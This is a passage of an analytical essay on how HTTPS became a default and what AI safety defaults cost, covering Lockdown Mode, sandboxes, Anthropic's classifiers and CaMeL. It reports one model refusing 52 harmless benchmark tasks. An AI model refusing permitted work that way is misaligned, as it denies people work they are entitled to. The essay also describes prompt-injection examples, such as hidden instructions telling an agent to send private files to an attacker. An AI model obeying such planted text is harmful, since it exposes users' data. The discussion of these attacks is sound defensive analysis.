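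Google had constrained the project from the beginning. At first EFF couldn't make a Chrome version, because Chrome gave add-ons no way to rewrite a request before it was sent. Outsiders can change a product only in ways its maker allows, and the maker can add restrictions later. Outsiders who want to make AI products safer face the same problem.

EFF announced the add-on's retirement in September 2021, once the main browsers had their own HTTPS settings, and ended it at the start of 2023. EFF wrote that the goal "was always to become redundant". By then the rules had protected some people who had never installed the add-on, because the Brave browser had used them for years.

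### The browsers' own switches

Mozilla added HTTPS-Only Mode to Firefox on 17 November 2020, as a setting users had to turn on. As Kerschbaumer, Gaibler and colleagues explain in *HTTPS-Only*, the mode needs no list, because Firefox tries HTTPS for every page and for every image and script within the page. If a page fails to load securely, Firefox shows a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue over HTTP. This addresses EFF's worry about falling back to HTTP, because Firefox does so only with the user's consent.

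Some servers don't respond over HTTPS, and in Mozilla's tests this could leave the user waiting up to 90 seconds. So if Firefox has no answer after three seconds, it sends a second request over HTTP in the background, containing the site's name but not the rest of the address. If the HTTP request gets through first, Firefox gives up on HTTPS and shows the warning.

Google announced a similar option for Chrome in July 2021. In the announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Google also said it would explore making the mode the default for everyone. Google released the option in September 2021, and EFF published instructions for it the same day, although Thompson and colleagues date it to 2022. In both Firefox and Chrome, users following the instructions had to scroll to the bottom of a settings page. Gmail's HTTPS setting had also once been at the bottom of a settings page.

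Few people turned the Firefox mode on. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, a 2025 Mozilla paper by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, reports that about two million users had ever done so, and about a third of those had turned it off again. The paper's measurements come from more than 140 million users, so roughly 1% had the mode on.

The paper also shows which mechanisms moved pages from HTTP to HTTPS. About 90% of page loads began as HTTPS. Another 1.7% began as HTTP and ended as HTTPS. The table lists the main ways this happened.

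| What upgraded the page | Who had to act | Share of upgraded page loads |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction from the site to use only HTTPS | The site's operator | 62.4% |
| HTTPS-First, Firefox's automatic attempt at HTTPS | Mozilla | 30.4% |
| Add-ons | The user | 3.3% |
| HTTPS-Only Mode | The user | 2.3% |

The two methods that depended on users account for less than 6% of the upgrades. HTTPS-First accounts for five times as many, although at the time Mozilla had turned it on only for private windows and for addresses people typed.

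This comparison may understate the share of upgrades made by add-ons, because Firefox credits each upgrade to the first mechanism that applies, and add-ons come last in the order. HTTPS-First is also much milder than HTTPS-Only Mode. When a secure connection fails, it goes back to HTTP without a warning, which happened in about 14% of attempts. Users therefore have little reason to turn it off, but they lose the protection against an attacker who deliberately blocks HTTPS. Mozilla was willing to make the feature a default only after weakening it in this way.

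### Why so few people choose protection

To install an add-on or turn on a strict mode, people have to know that both the threat and the remedy exist. Then they have to find the setting and accept a visible inconvenience in return for a benefit they rarely notice, such as nobody stealing their password.

HTTPS-Only Mode caused little inconvenience. Among about 103,000 people who had turned it on in its first month, the median user saw 4.3 warnings per 1,000 page visits, and a third saw none. But these people had chosen the mode, and Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 92.8% of their page loads were already HTTPS, compared with 84% for Firefox overall. Ordinary users would probably have seen more warnings. People who choose a protective setting tend to be careful already, so an optional mode often misses the people who need it most.

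Optional modes are still useful as experiments. Mozilla learned from the same volunteers that 73% of old HTTP addresses worked over HTTPS, which was good evidence that browsers could try HTTPS first for everyone.

Psychologists have studied the effect of defaults in many other settings. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies comparing people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research, but effects varied widely between studies.

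Mertens, Herberz and colleagues studied a broader class of interventions, called nudges, in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022). Nudges change how a choice is presented without removing any option. Across more than 200 studies, the average effect was 0.43. Journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies comes out too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in a reply the same year, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, and estimated an overall effect of 0.04, which was compatible with zero. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive.

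The figure of 0.68 is therefore probably too high, though nobody knows by how much. This matters less for software, where defaults should have a stronger effect. In a typical experiment, people see the question with one answer already filled in, but Firefox users never see the question unless they go looking for it.

Optional settings can reach far more than 1% of users when the danger is in the news, as Facebook's did after Firesheep, but even then most users stayed unprotected.

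### Lockdown Mode and sandboxes

OpenAI's closest equivalent to HTTPS-Only Mode is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. It defends against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file and an AI system mistakes it for instructions. For example, an attacker might hide a line on a web page instructing ChatGPT to look up the user's private documents and send them to the attacker. Lockdown Mode blocks most of the routes by which the documents could get out, but it doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading the hidden line or being misled by it.

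The user gives up a lot in exchange. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It can't download files, do long research tasks or work as an agent. Personal accounts also lose much of their live access to outside services, including shopping and personal finance features. A user can suspend the mode for a single chat.

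OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and a June update extended it to personal accounts. OpenAI said the mode was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. OpenAI did not report uptake figures in either document.

Firefox's strict mode required an extra click from the median user on about four pages in a thousand, and that number fell every year as more sites adopted HTTPS. Lockdown Mode removes whole features, and users will lose more by turning it on as ChatGPT does more of its work through outside connections. Google could reasonably expect its strict mode to become tolerable for everybody if it waited, but OpenAI has no such reason to wait.

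Coding agents have a similar protection called a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. When Anthropic added one to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, developers had to turn it on with a command. The agent could then change files only inside the project's folder and connect only to approved sites. A task that needed anything else, such as a software library on an unapproved server, had to wait for the developer's approval.

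Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restricts network access by default, but the developer can lift the restriction. The settings screen labels this "Elevated Risk" and explains what might go wrong. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect this setting, so a user can lock down ChatGPT and still have a coding agent with internet access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many developers keep these restrictions on.

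### What an outsider can change

Outsiders built HTTPS Everywhere, and it worked because websites could already encrypt their pages, which was the difficult part. The add-on only had to make the browser request the encrypted version. Outsiders can't do the same for a hosted AI model, which runs on the company's computers. They can control what goes into it, what comes out and what it can reach, but they can't change the behaviour the company trained into it.

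Outsiders can do more to secure agents that run on the user's own computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies the type of agent that OpenClaw made popular. OpenClaw is a free program that can work with a person's files, email and calendar. Some developers have built secure wrappers that run an existing agent inside a sandbox, because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone. Docker Sandbox works with many agents, while NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, is made for OpenClaw.

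A wrapper can stop an agent from reaching a folder, but it doesn't make the agent harder to fool. Pirch and colleagues examined four systems, including NemoClaw, and found that all four fed trusted instructions and untrusted text into the model together, which makes prompt injection possible. They also found that running these agents safely took detailed technical knowledge and careful configuration. Like HTTPS Everywhere, wrappers mainly suit people who already know why they need them.

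The parallel with HTTPS Everywhere holds for only some AI defaults. An outsider's tool can limit an agent's actions and connections. In principle, it could also go through a user's AI accounts and turn off training on their conversations. That would be very close to what HTTPS Everywhere did, because the company already offers the setting. An add-on could block a hosted chatbot but could not retrain it.

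### Blocking Recall from outside

An outside company that already has many users can block another company's feature for all of them at once. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began to block Recall, the Windows feature that Microsoft had switched to off by default after public criticism. jlund (2025) explains in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Microsoft had given app developers no setting to keep their windows out of Recall. Signal therefore used a Windows feature intended for films, which marks a window as copyrighted so that it appears black in any screenshot.

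Besides blocking Recall, the method prevents users from taking their own screenshots of Signal, and some screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight may stop working properly. Users can turn the protection off after a warning. It also covers only one computer, so Recall may still capture a message on the recipient's computer if the recipient has turned the protection off.

Brave announced its own block on Recall in July 2025, and it inconvenienced users less. Microsoft already excluded private browsing windows from Recall, so Brave made its browser identify every tab to Windows as private. Recall then skipped them all, and ordinary screenshots still worked. Microsoft had given browsers a better way to opt out of Recall than it had given messaging apps.

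Both blocks were on by default, so they reached users who had never heard of Recall. The useful figure is therefore how many people turn the protection off, rather than how many adopt it, and neither company seems to have published that number. The blocks make a difference only on computers where someone has turned Recall on, which limits how many people they protect.

### From option to default

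Google made Chrome's strict mode the default just over five years after announcing it as an option. None of the optional AI modes described here has become a default. Lockdown Mode became available to more people in 2026, but it was still optional, and OpenAI says on its help page that it "is not intended for everyone".

OpenAI's protections for teenagers come closer, since automatic settings followed the optional parental controls within months. But the automatic settings apply only to teenagers and are a different feature from the parental controls.

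OpenAI seems to be taking a different direction from Google on prompt injection. It plans to remove the "Elevated Risk" label from a feature once its security has improved enough for general use. If that works, the connected version of ChatGPT will become safe enough to stay the default, and most people will never need Lockdown Mode. Some milder protections already apply automatically, including measures against leaking data through web addresses. Firefox similarly kept its strict mode optional and made a weaker version automatic, but it had a proven remedy to apply, which OpenAI doesn't have yet.

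## Lowering the cost of the safer option

In early 2015, HTTPS still required money and work from site owners, and many didn't think it was worth the trouble. By the time Chrome began warning every user about insecure sites, most site owners could get it free with little or no work.

### What HTTPS cost a site before 2015

In mid-2015, the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019). A wildcard certificate, which also covers the domain's subdomains, cost an average of $766. Prices for a single-domain certificate ranged from $69 to $399, although browsers treated the cheapest and most expensive identically.

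A careful shopper could pay much less. *How Let's Encrypt Changed Everything*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk by a former chief technology officer of the authority GlobalSign, puts the price from resellers at $3 to $5 by 2015. Another authority, StartCom, had given free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. This became a problem when a serious flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to cancel their certificates.

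Site operators could avoid the fee more easily than the work of setting up HTTPS. An operator had to generate a secret key, request a certificate, prove control of the domain and wait, sometimes for days. The operator then had to configure the server, which many people did by copying commands from a tutorial. Installation often took administrators over an hour. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

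Operators had to repeat all this every year or so, and about one in five certificates expired before anyone renewed them. Browsers warned visitors about expired certificates but, at the time, not about plain HTTP, so a site that had adopted HTTPS and missed a renewal looked less trustworthy than one that had never adopted it.

Encryption also took processor time and delayed the first page load, which is why Google had worried about slowing Gmail down. Both problems shrank as hardware and software improved, without much help from campaigners. In 2019, Aas and colleagues described the overhead as negligible for typical sites.

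The last task was repairing pages with insecure parts, such as other companies' advertisements, by finding the old HTTP addresses and changing them. From 2015, browsers began to support an instruction to request every part of a page over HTTPS, which saved much of this editing. It didn't help if the advertising company had no HTTPS version.

### Automatic certificates

In 2012 two groups were working on the certificate problem separately, one at the University of Michigan and EFF and the other at Mozilla. They joined forces in May 2013 and founded ISRG to run Let's Encrypt. Their solution was a protocol called ACME, which lets software on a web server deal with the certificate authority directly. For a site called bakery.example, it works like this:

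1. The server's software asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for bakery.example, and signs the request with a key that identifies its account.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The software usually puts this value in a file at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches the file over HTTP. Only someone who controls the site should be able to put it there. Alternatively, the software can publish a value in the domain's DNS records, the directory entries that turn its name into an address.
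3. The software sends the site's public key. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate containing that key, and the software installs it.
4. Before the certificate expires, the software repeats the process without involving anyone.

Even Let's Encrypt's staff can't issue a certificate by hand. Aas and colleagues counted 266 million successful proofs of domain control in a 90-day period in 2019. Of these, 86% used the file method and 13% used DNS.

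The certificates last only 90 days. Few people want to renew them by hand every quarter, so operators are pushed to automate renewal, and then nobody has to remember the date.

One early method of proving control of a domain required the applicant's server to present a special certificate that Let's Encrypt had specified. In early 2018 Franz Rosén found that many hosting companies let customers upload certificates for domains they didn't own, so a customer could pass the test for somebody else's site on the same server. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately and later replaced it. Because one organisation ran the test, it could fix the flaw without waiting for millions of site owners to act.

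Automation also made certificates cheap to produce. ISRG expected to spend about $3.3 million in 2019, mostly on staff, according to Aas and colleagues. It had already reached a rate of a million certificates a day, at which each one would cost less than a cent. When ISRG was starting out, buying a certificate authority that browsers already trusted would have cost between $1 million and $8 million, so it instead persuaded an existing authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates.

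EFF (2015) reported that Let's Encrypt opened to the public on 3 December 2015 and issued over 130,000 certificates in its first two weeks. *10 Years of Let's Encrypt* (Willison, 2025) quotes later figures showing that the millionth certificate came in March 2016, and that by late 2025 Let's Encrypt was frequently issuing ten million a day and approaching one billion websites. The number of sites is the better measure of growth, because a site using 90-day certificates must replace them at least four times a year.

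The blog post on Unmitigated Risk, written by someone who also advised Let's Encrypt, argues that people who credit this success to the price are "dead wrong". It points out that free certificates already existed, as did automatic ones. But each certificate authority had its own system, and a customer who had written software for one couldn't easily move to another. ACME was an open standard, so customers could switch authorities by changing a setting.

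The author has a stake in this history, since GlobalSign sold one of the earlier systems. Still, the argument fits the dates, because StartCom had offered free certificates for four years without HTTPS becoming normal. Price and automation are also hard to separate. Even a three-dollar certificate requires someone to enter card details, so a fully automated process more or less has to be free.

The rest of the industry is now moving the same way. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, decided to cut the maximum life of all certificates to 47 days by 2029. Renewing them by hand that often will hardly be practical for anyone.

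### A faster protocol, for encrypted sites only

Let's Encrypt made HTTPS cheaper, and HTTP/2, which became a standard in 2015, gave sites a positive reason to want it. Under the older version of HTTP, a browser typically opened about six connections to a site and used each for one request at a time, so a page with a hundred small images had to load them in batches. HTTP/2 lets the browser send many requests at once over a single connection, and it compresses the information sent with each one.

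The HTTP/2 standard allows unencrypted connections, but the major browser makers chose to support it only over HTTPS. One technical reason was that network equipment often mishandles traffic it doesn't recognise, and encryption hides the traffic from that equipment. Sites therefore had to adopt HTTPS to get HTTP/2's speed. For a page with many small files, the secure version could now load faster than the insecure one.

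The speed gain came from HTTP/2 rather than from encryption, and unencrypted HTTP/2 would have been just as quick. But browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so sites that wanted the speed had to adopt HTTPS. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the spread of HTTPS, because HTTP/2 and Let's Encrypt arrived in the same year.

TLS 1.3, finished in 2018, shortened the delay that encryption adds by setting up a connection in one round trip instead of two. For Facebook's user in Jakarta, that would cut the delay from 600 milliseconds to 300.

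### A cost that stayed

Some remote places get their internet over a slow satellite link. A local caching server can help by keeping a copy of each page someone loads and giving it to the next person who asks, so the page crosses the link only once. In 2018 Willison drew attention to an article by the web developer Eric Meyer on how HTTPS breaks this arrangement. The caching server can't read an encrypted page, so it can't reuse it, and every request has to cross the link.

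Better engineering can't fully solve the caching problem, because HTTPS exists to stop machines between the user and the website from reading pages. An administrator can configure every computer to let the caching server decrypt its traffic, but users then have to trust whoever runs that server. HTTPS therefore did withhold something useful by design. It became the default anyway because only a small group lost anything, and they had little say.

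### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of an AI safeguard falling in cost. These are extra AI models that read the user's request and the main model's answer, and stop the answer if it appears to help with, say, a chemical weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

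*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that was very hard to get past but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, too much for any company to ship it. The team then added many more harmless subjects to the constitution, adjusted the threshold for blocking and used a smaller model as the classifier. Refusals fell to about 1.74% with the same broad list of forbidden subjects.

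A version of the classifier that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, a small number for estimating a rate. The increase was also more noticeable among chemistry questions, so chemistry students were more likely than the average user to have a question refused.

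*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less computing. While the main model writes an answer, it produces large sets of internal numbers that it would normally discard. A very small calculation, called a probe, uses those numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The probe adds almost no computing because the main model has already produced the numbers. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, which helps to make the final decision. A false alarm from the probe uses a little extra computing, and the user never sees it.

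Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that needs 3.5% of the computing that the earlier one did and adds about 1% to the main model's own computing. This saving didn't weaken protection, since testers found serious gaps less often than before.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic, an 87% drop from 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Both rates count every refused request, including any that deserved refusal, so the true rate of wrongful refusals should be somewhat lower.

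Other safeguards still make a model less useful or more expensive to run. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for prompt injection, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With the filter on, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences that make a model read or write more text increase running time and cost.

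### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, restricts what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a list of job applicants and send the summary to Julie. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the list, has it summarised and sends the summary to Julie. A second model reads the list and writes the summary, but it can't use any tools. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the list to email the list to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it, but the program has no step that emails a stranger.

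*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many harmless tasks agents completed with and without this protection. In the systems tested, a central agent delegated work to several others, and each agent had its own CaMeL. One set of 112 tasks concerned industrial equipment, and another of 97 concerned email, banking, travel and workplace chat.

| Model | Industrial tasks, without and with CaMeL | Office and personal tasks, without and with CaMeL |
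|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0% | 91.1%, 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1% | 86.6%, 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3% | 78.4%, 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4% | 76.3%, 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3%, 20.5% | 27.8%, 13.4% |

(For the second set, Fable 5's figures cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse. It refused the other 52 although they were harmless, possibly because they resembled a security test.)

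Every model lost tasks, but the stronger models generally lost fewer. Fable 5 was an exception on the industrial tasks, where it lost 21 points. Most of these percentages have a margin of error of six to ten points, so the smallest losses could be partly due to chance.

In return, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. On this evidence, a company that made CaMeL the default for GPT-5.5 would give up 13 tasks in every hundred for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target do better than the ones in the test. That is a good reason to want CaMeL, but the benefit is much harder to show a product manager than the lost tasks.

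CaMeL can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL took between ten and a hundred times as long to run as an unprotected agent.

Some of the failures are easy to fix. CaMeL's planner needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and developers can write that down once for each tool. Most of the failures have a deeper cause, which is that the agent commits to a plan before it sees any data. If a user says "read my landlord's email and do what it asks", the useful plan depends on the email. Preventing the agent from taking new steps based on an email protects it from malicious emails, but also stops it from carrying out the landlord's request.

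Agents lose more performance when they depend more on what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied a similar design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click may change what should happen next. Those agents retained up to 57% of their performance.

### Rules that cost nothing

Safety can be much easier to achieve for agents with a narrow job. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied symbolic guardrails, which are rules enforced by ordinary program code. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service agent never to let a customer cancel another passenger's ticket. If this rule appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may break it. With a symbolic guardrail, the cancellation tool compares the customer's name with the name on the ticket and rejects the request if they differ.

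Hong and colleagues reviewed the safety requirements for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks. The rest involved judgement, such as a rule against making things up.

They then ran the agents with and without the checks. Without the checks, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 20% to 23% of ordinary tasks, depending on the agent, even though its instructions included the rules. The checks made it unable to break those rules. They also raised the share of tasks it completed from 59% to 72% in the car, from 59% to 67% with the medical records, and from 68% to 70% for the airline, where the difference was one task out of 50. Completion probably rose because a blocked agent gets an error message identifying the rule its action would have broken, so it can try something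 else.

The checks interfere so little with the agent's work partly because they block only actions its owner never wanted. For example, an airline doesn't count it as a failed task when its agent refuses to refund a non-refundable ticket, though the passenger may be disappointed.

This approach depends on knowing the rules in advance. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety tests for agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents came with a checkable set of rules that applied across tasks. For the medical assistant, they had to use AI models to write the rules. An agent that may do anything on a person's computer has no equivalent of the airline's rulebook, because deleting a folder may be a disaster or what the user wants, depending on the situation.

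### A simple sum

A rough formula makes these costs comparable:

cost per request = added computing + (wrongful refusal rate × value of a blocked legitimate request) + value of tasks the agent can no longer do

Suppose a request costs one cent in computing, and a user loses one dollar's worth of help when the system wrongly refuses. Both values are invented for the example. The last term is zero for Anthropic's classifiers, because they don't take any tools away from an agent. If every added refusal is wrongful, a million requests cost the following:

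| System | Added computing | Wrongful refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers, as first reported | 23.7%, or $2,370 | 3,800, or $3,800 | $6,170 |
| 2025 classifiers, with the refusal rate measured in 2026 | 23.7%, or $2,370 | 730, or $730 | $3,100 |
| 2026 classifiers | about 1%, or $100 | 500, or $500 | $600 |

The cost per request falls from about 0.6 cents, or 0.3 cents with the later refusal rate, to 0.06 cents. Fewer refusals account for more than half of the saving from 0.6 cents, while cheaper computing accounts for nine-tenths of the saving from 0.3 cents. The prototype's refusals alone would have cost around $440,000.

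The system's cost depends heavily on the value of a blocked request. If that value is ten dollars instead of one, the 2026 system costs $5,100 per million requests, nearly all of it from refusals, so a further cut in computing would hardly lower the total.

Most of CaMeL's cost comes from the last term, the tasks the agent can no longer do. GPT-5.5's completion rate on the office and personal tasks was 13.4 percentage points lower with CaMeL, so the agent would no longer be able to do 134,000 of every million such tasks. At one dollar each, that is $134,000, over 200 times the cost of the 2026 classifiers. The same calculation for the industrial tasks gives $54,000. People's real requests will differ from both sets of test tasks, but not by enough to make CaMeL as cheap as the classifiers.

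The formula covers only costs, so a company would still have to weigh them against the harm prevented. The formula also omits the time users spend answering permission prompts.

### Where safety means withholding an ability

Engineering can reduce the first two terms of the formula, as it reduced the price and labour of HTTPS. The third is harder to reduce when the lost ability is itself dangerous. A better CaMeL may recover the tasks it loses through poor planning, but it can't let an agent obey instructions in an email while guaranteeing that it never does. Engineering can't eliminate every wrongful refusal either, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

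This distinction helps test Sidhpurwala and colleagues' objection that AI differs from HTTPS because making a model safe may mean limiting what it can do.

| Safety default | What users lose | Can engineering remove the loss? | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking help with chemical weapons | A few legitimate answers, mostly in chemistry | Mostly | For some specialists |
| Fixed rules for an agent with a narrow job | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
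| Stopping a general agent from acting on what it reads | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Partly | Yes |
| Cutting off outside connections, as in Lockdown Mode | Whole features | Only with a real remedy for prompt injection | Yes |
| Teenage settings based on an age estimate | Adult features, for adults whom the system misjudges | Partly | For misjudged adults |
| Leaving conversations out of training | Nothing in the current model | Not needed | No |

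The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents connected to a person's email, files and accounts. A bad default can do the most damage in these products, so the objection is more serious than a count of the table's rows would suggest. It is mostly out of date for chatbots and narrow business agents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote in 2024, before Anthropic published either classifier system.

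They also argued that security practices spread when developers can adopt them separately from their main product. On this point, Anthropic's success is less encouraging than its efficiency suggests. The 2025 classifiers worked from the text of a conversation, so in principle they could protect any company's model. The 2026 system needs little extra computing because its probe uses the internal numbers of one particular model, and Anthropic has to train a probe for each model it protects. A business that rents a model over the internet normally can't add its own probe because it can't see those numbers. A more efficient probe therefore helps only the customers of a company that chooses to build one, unlike Let's Encrypt, which reduced the cost of HTTPS for any site that wanted it.

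## Defaults set by hosting companies, cloud platforms and software kits

Free certificates helped only the site owners who got one. Many people with small websites rented space from a company that managed the server, so they had no reason to think about certificates. The hosting company could switch their sites to HTTPS for them, and EFF noted in 2016 that a single host could do this for hundreds of thousands or even millions of customers.

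In AI, the cloud platforms that rent models to developers also set defaults that reach many products at once. So do the groups that maintain software kits, the ready-made code developers use to build agents. But their customers disagree far more about what they want.

### Cloudflare and the unencrypted half of the connection

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. The visitor's browser connects to a nearby Cloudflare machine, which fetches the page from the site's own server if it doesn't already have a copy. In September 2014 Cloudflare began to support HTTPS for every site it served, including about 2 million on its free plan. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, estimated in *Introducing Universal SSL* that this would double the number of active sites supporting encryption. As a large intermediary, Cloudflare was able to make this change 15 months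 before Let's Encrypt opened to the public.

To offer free HTTPS, Cloudflare first had to work around a shortage of internet addresses. In the original design of HTTPS, the browser encrypted the name of the site it was requesting, so a server couldn't tell which of several certificates to present. Each certificate therefore needed its own address, and Cloudflare didn't have millions of spare addresses. Newer browsers sent the name unencrypted at the start, and Cloudflare limited free HTTPS to those browsers, which made over 80% of requests worldwide but only 52% in Iran.

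Most of the free sites had no certificate on their own servers. Cloudflare defaulted them to Flexible mode, which encrypted the link between the visitor and Cloudflare but left the link between Cloudflare and the site's server as plain HTTP. Someone on the visitor's café Wi-Fi could no longer read the page, but someone on the network near the server still could. The visitor saw a padlock whether or not the second link was encrypted. Prince urged owners to install a certificate on their servers and choose a stricter mode, and told SC Magazine that the biggest risk was spying by national governments.

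Cloudflare's *Automatically Secure* (2025) describes a tool, introduced in 2021, that tested a customer's server and recommended the most secure encryption mode the server could support. More than two million domains used the tool, but their owners followed only 30% of its recommendations, even though accepting one took little more than pressing a button.

Cloudflare then built a system that makes the change automatically. It downloads a site's pages over both HTTP and HTTPS and compares them. If they match, it moves 1% of the site's traffic to the safer mode, then gradually moves the rest, reverting if connections fail. By September 2025 the system had upgraded about 6 million domains, more than 4 million of which had used plain HTTP for the link to the server. For about 2.2 million of those, the new mode encrypts the link but doesn't check the server's certificate, so an attacker who can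 intercept the traffic could still pose as the server.

Flexible mode was probably a sensible compromise in 2014, because most of these sites would otherwise have had no encryption. But Cloudflare's *Automatic (secure) transmission* acknowledges that the old defaults stayed in place after customers' servers became able to support better ones.

### WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace

Companies that host blogs and shops followed in 2016. They differed in how much they left to the site's owner.

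| Host | Date | Sites covered | What the owner still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | September 2014 | about 2 million on the free plan | Set up a redirect to HTTPS, and install a certificate to encrypt the link to the server |
| WordPress.com | January to April 2016 | over 1 million with their own domain names | Nothing |
| Shopify | early 2016 | over 200,000 shops | Click to activate the certificate |
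| Squarespace | 2016 | millions of domains | Change a setting, until Squarespace moved everyone |

Only WordPress.com's customers could get the full benefit without doing anything. WordPress.com had encrypted blogs at its own addresses since 2014, according to WP Tavern, and in April 2016 it extended encryption to customers who used their own domain names. Fortune (2016) reported that the feature was free.

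Squarespace issued a certificate for every customer's domain, but at launch its settings page had an "Insecure (default)" option that let visitors keep using HTTP. Squarespace said it would soon move all sites to the secure setting. Shopify (2016) likewise obtained certificates, then asked each shopkeeper to click a button.

Many shops' designs contained images with old HTTP addresses, and Shopify had already done the difficult work of processing every design to replace them (Shopify, 2020). Otherwise, 200,000 shopkeepers would have had to find and fix the addresses themselves.

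It's hard to say how much of the growth in HTTPS came from hosts. The Christian Science Monitor's *WordPress joins movement toward HTTPS encryption* reported that the number of domains with HTTPS, about 16.5 million, rose 8% on the day in January 2016 when WordPress.com began its switch. That is an increase of about 1.3 million, but WordPress.com had planned the change for only 600,000 domains and completed about 100,000. Most of the increase must have come from other sites, or from a difference in counting.

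*No domain left behind* (2016) found that 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates were hosted by three companies: Shopify, the French company OVH and Automattic, which owns WordPress.com. Aas and colleagues reported that by 2019, the largest hosts that automatically supplied certificates to all their customers accounted for 34% of the names on Let's Encrypt certificates. The two studies count different things, but hosts seem to have been responsible for between a third and a half of Let's Encrypt's reach.

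### Why it paid the hosts

A hosting company can spread the cost of one engineering project over all its customers. Squarespace wrote its own software for requesting certificates and built several services around it, which a small business would not do for a single website. Once the system worked, adding HTTPS to another site cost Squarespace almost nothing.

Automation also saved the hosts labour. Shopify had been adding domains to certificates by hand for customers on its Plus plan. Fernelius (2021), who interviewed a Shopify manager for Let's Encrypt's website, reports that the security team took weeks to obtain certificates this way, and that replacing all of them in an emergency would have taken over 100 days. Shopify moved more than 680,000 domains to Let's Encrypt in 2016 and had 4.5 million there by 2021.

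HTTPS also gave the hosts' customers benefits they wanted. Google had announced in 2014 that it would rank HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results, and WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace all mentioned search rankings when they announced their changes. Shopify added that shoppers look for the padlock before they buy. Cloudflare's customers got SPDY, which required encryption and was the forerunner of HTTP/2.

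Cloudflare took the clearest financial risk when it made encryption free, because encryption was one reason customers upgraded to a paid plan, which started at $20 a month. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, wrote that the board backed the change unanimously even if it reduced revenue in the short term. Customers still had a reason to upgrade, since only the paid plans supported older browsers.

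These companies had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival that left encryption off. A few customers might have lost an old advert that worked only over HTTP, but hardly anyone would have moved a shop or blog to another host to avoid HTTPS.

### Content filters on cloud platforms

Developers who build apps on another company's AI model often access it through a cloud platform. The platform can add a content filter that scores requests and answers for categories such as hate speech or sexual material and blocks those that score above a threshold. The default threshold applies to every app whose developer hasn't changed it.

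| Platform | Adjustable filters by default | Default threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API, October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | None | Any developer, for each request |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, 2024 | On | Blocks medium and high severity | Any customer may move the threshold, but switching filters off requires Microsoft's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock, 2024 | Off | None until the customer creates a filter and attaches it to requests | The customer |

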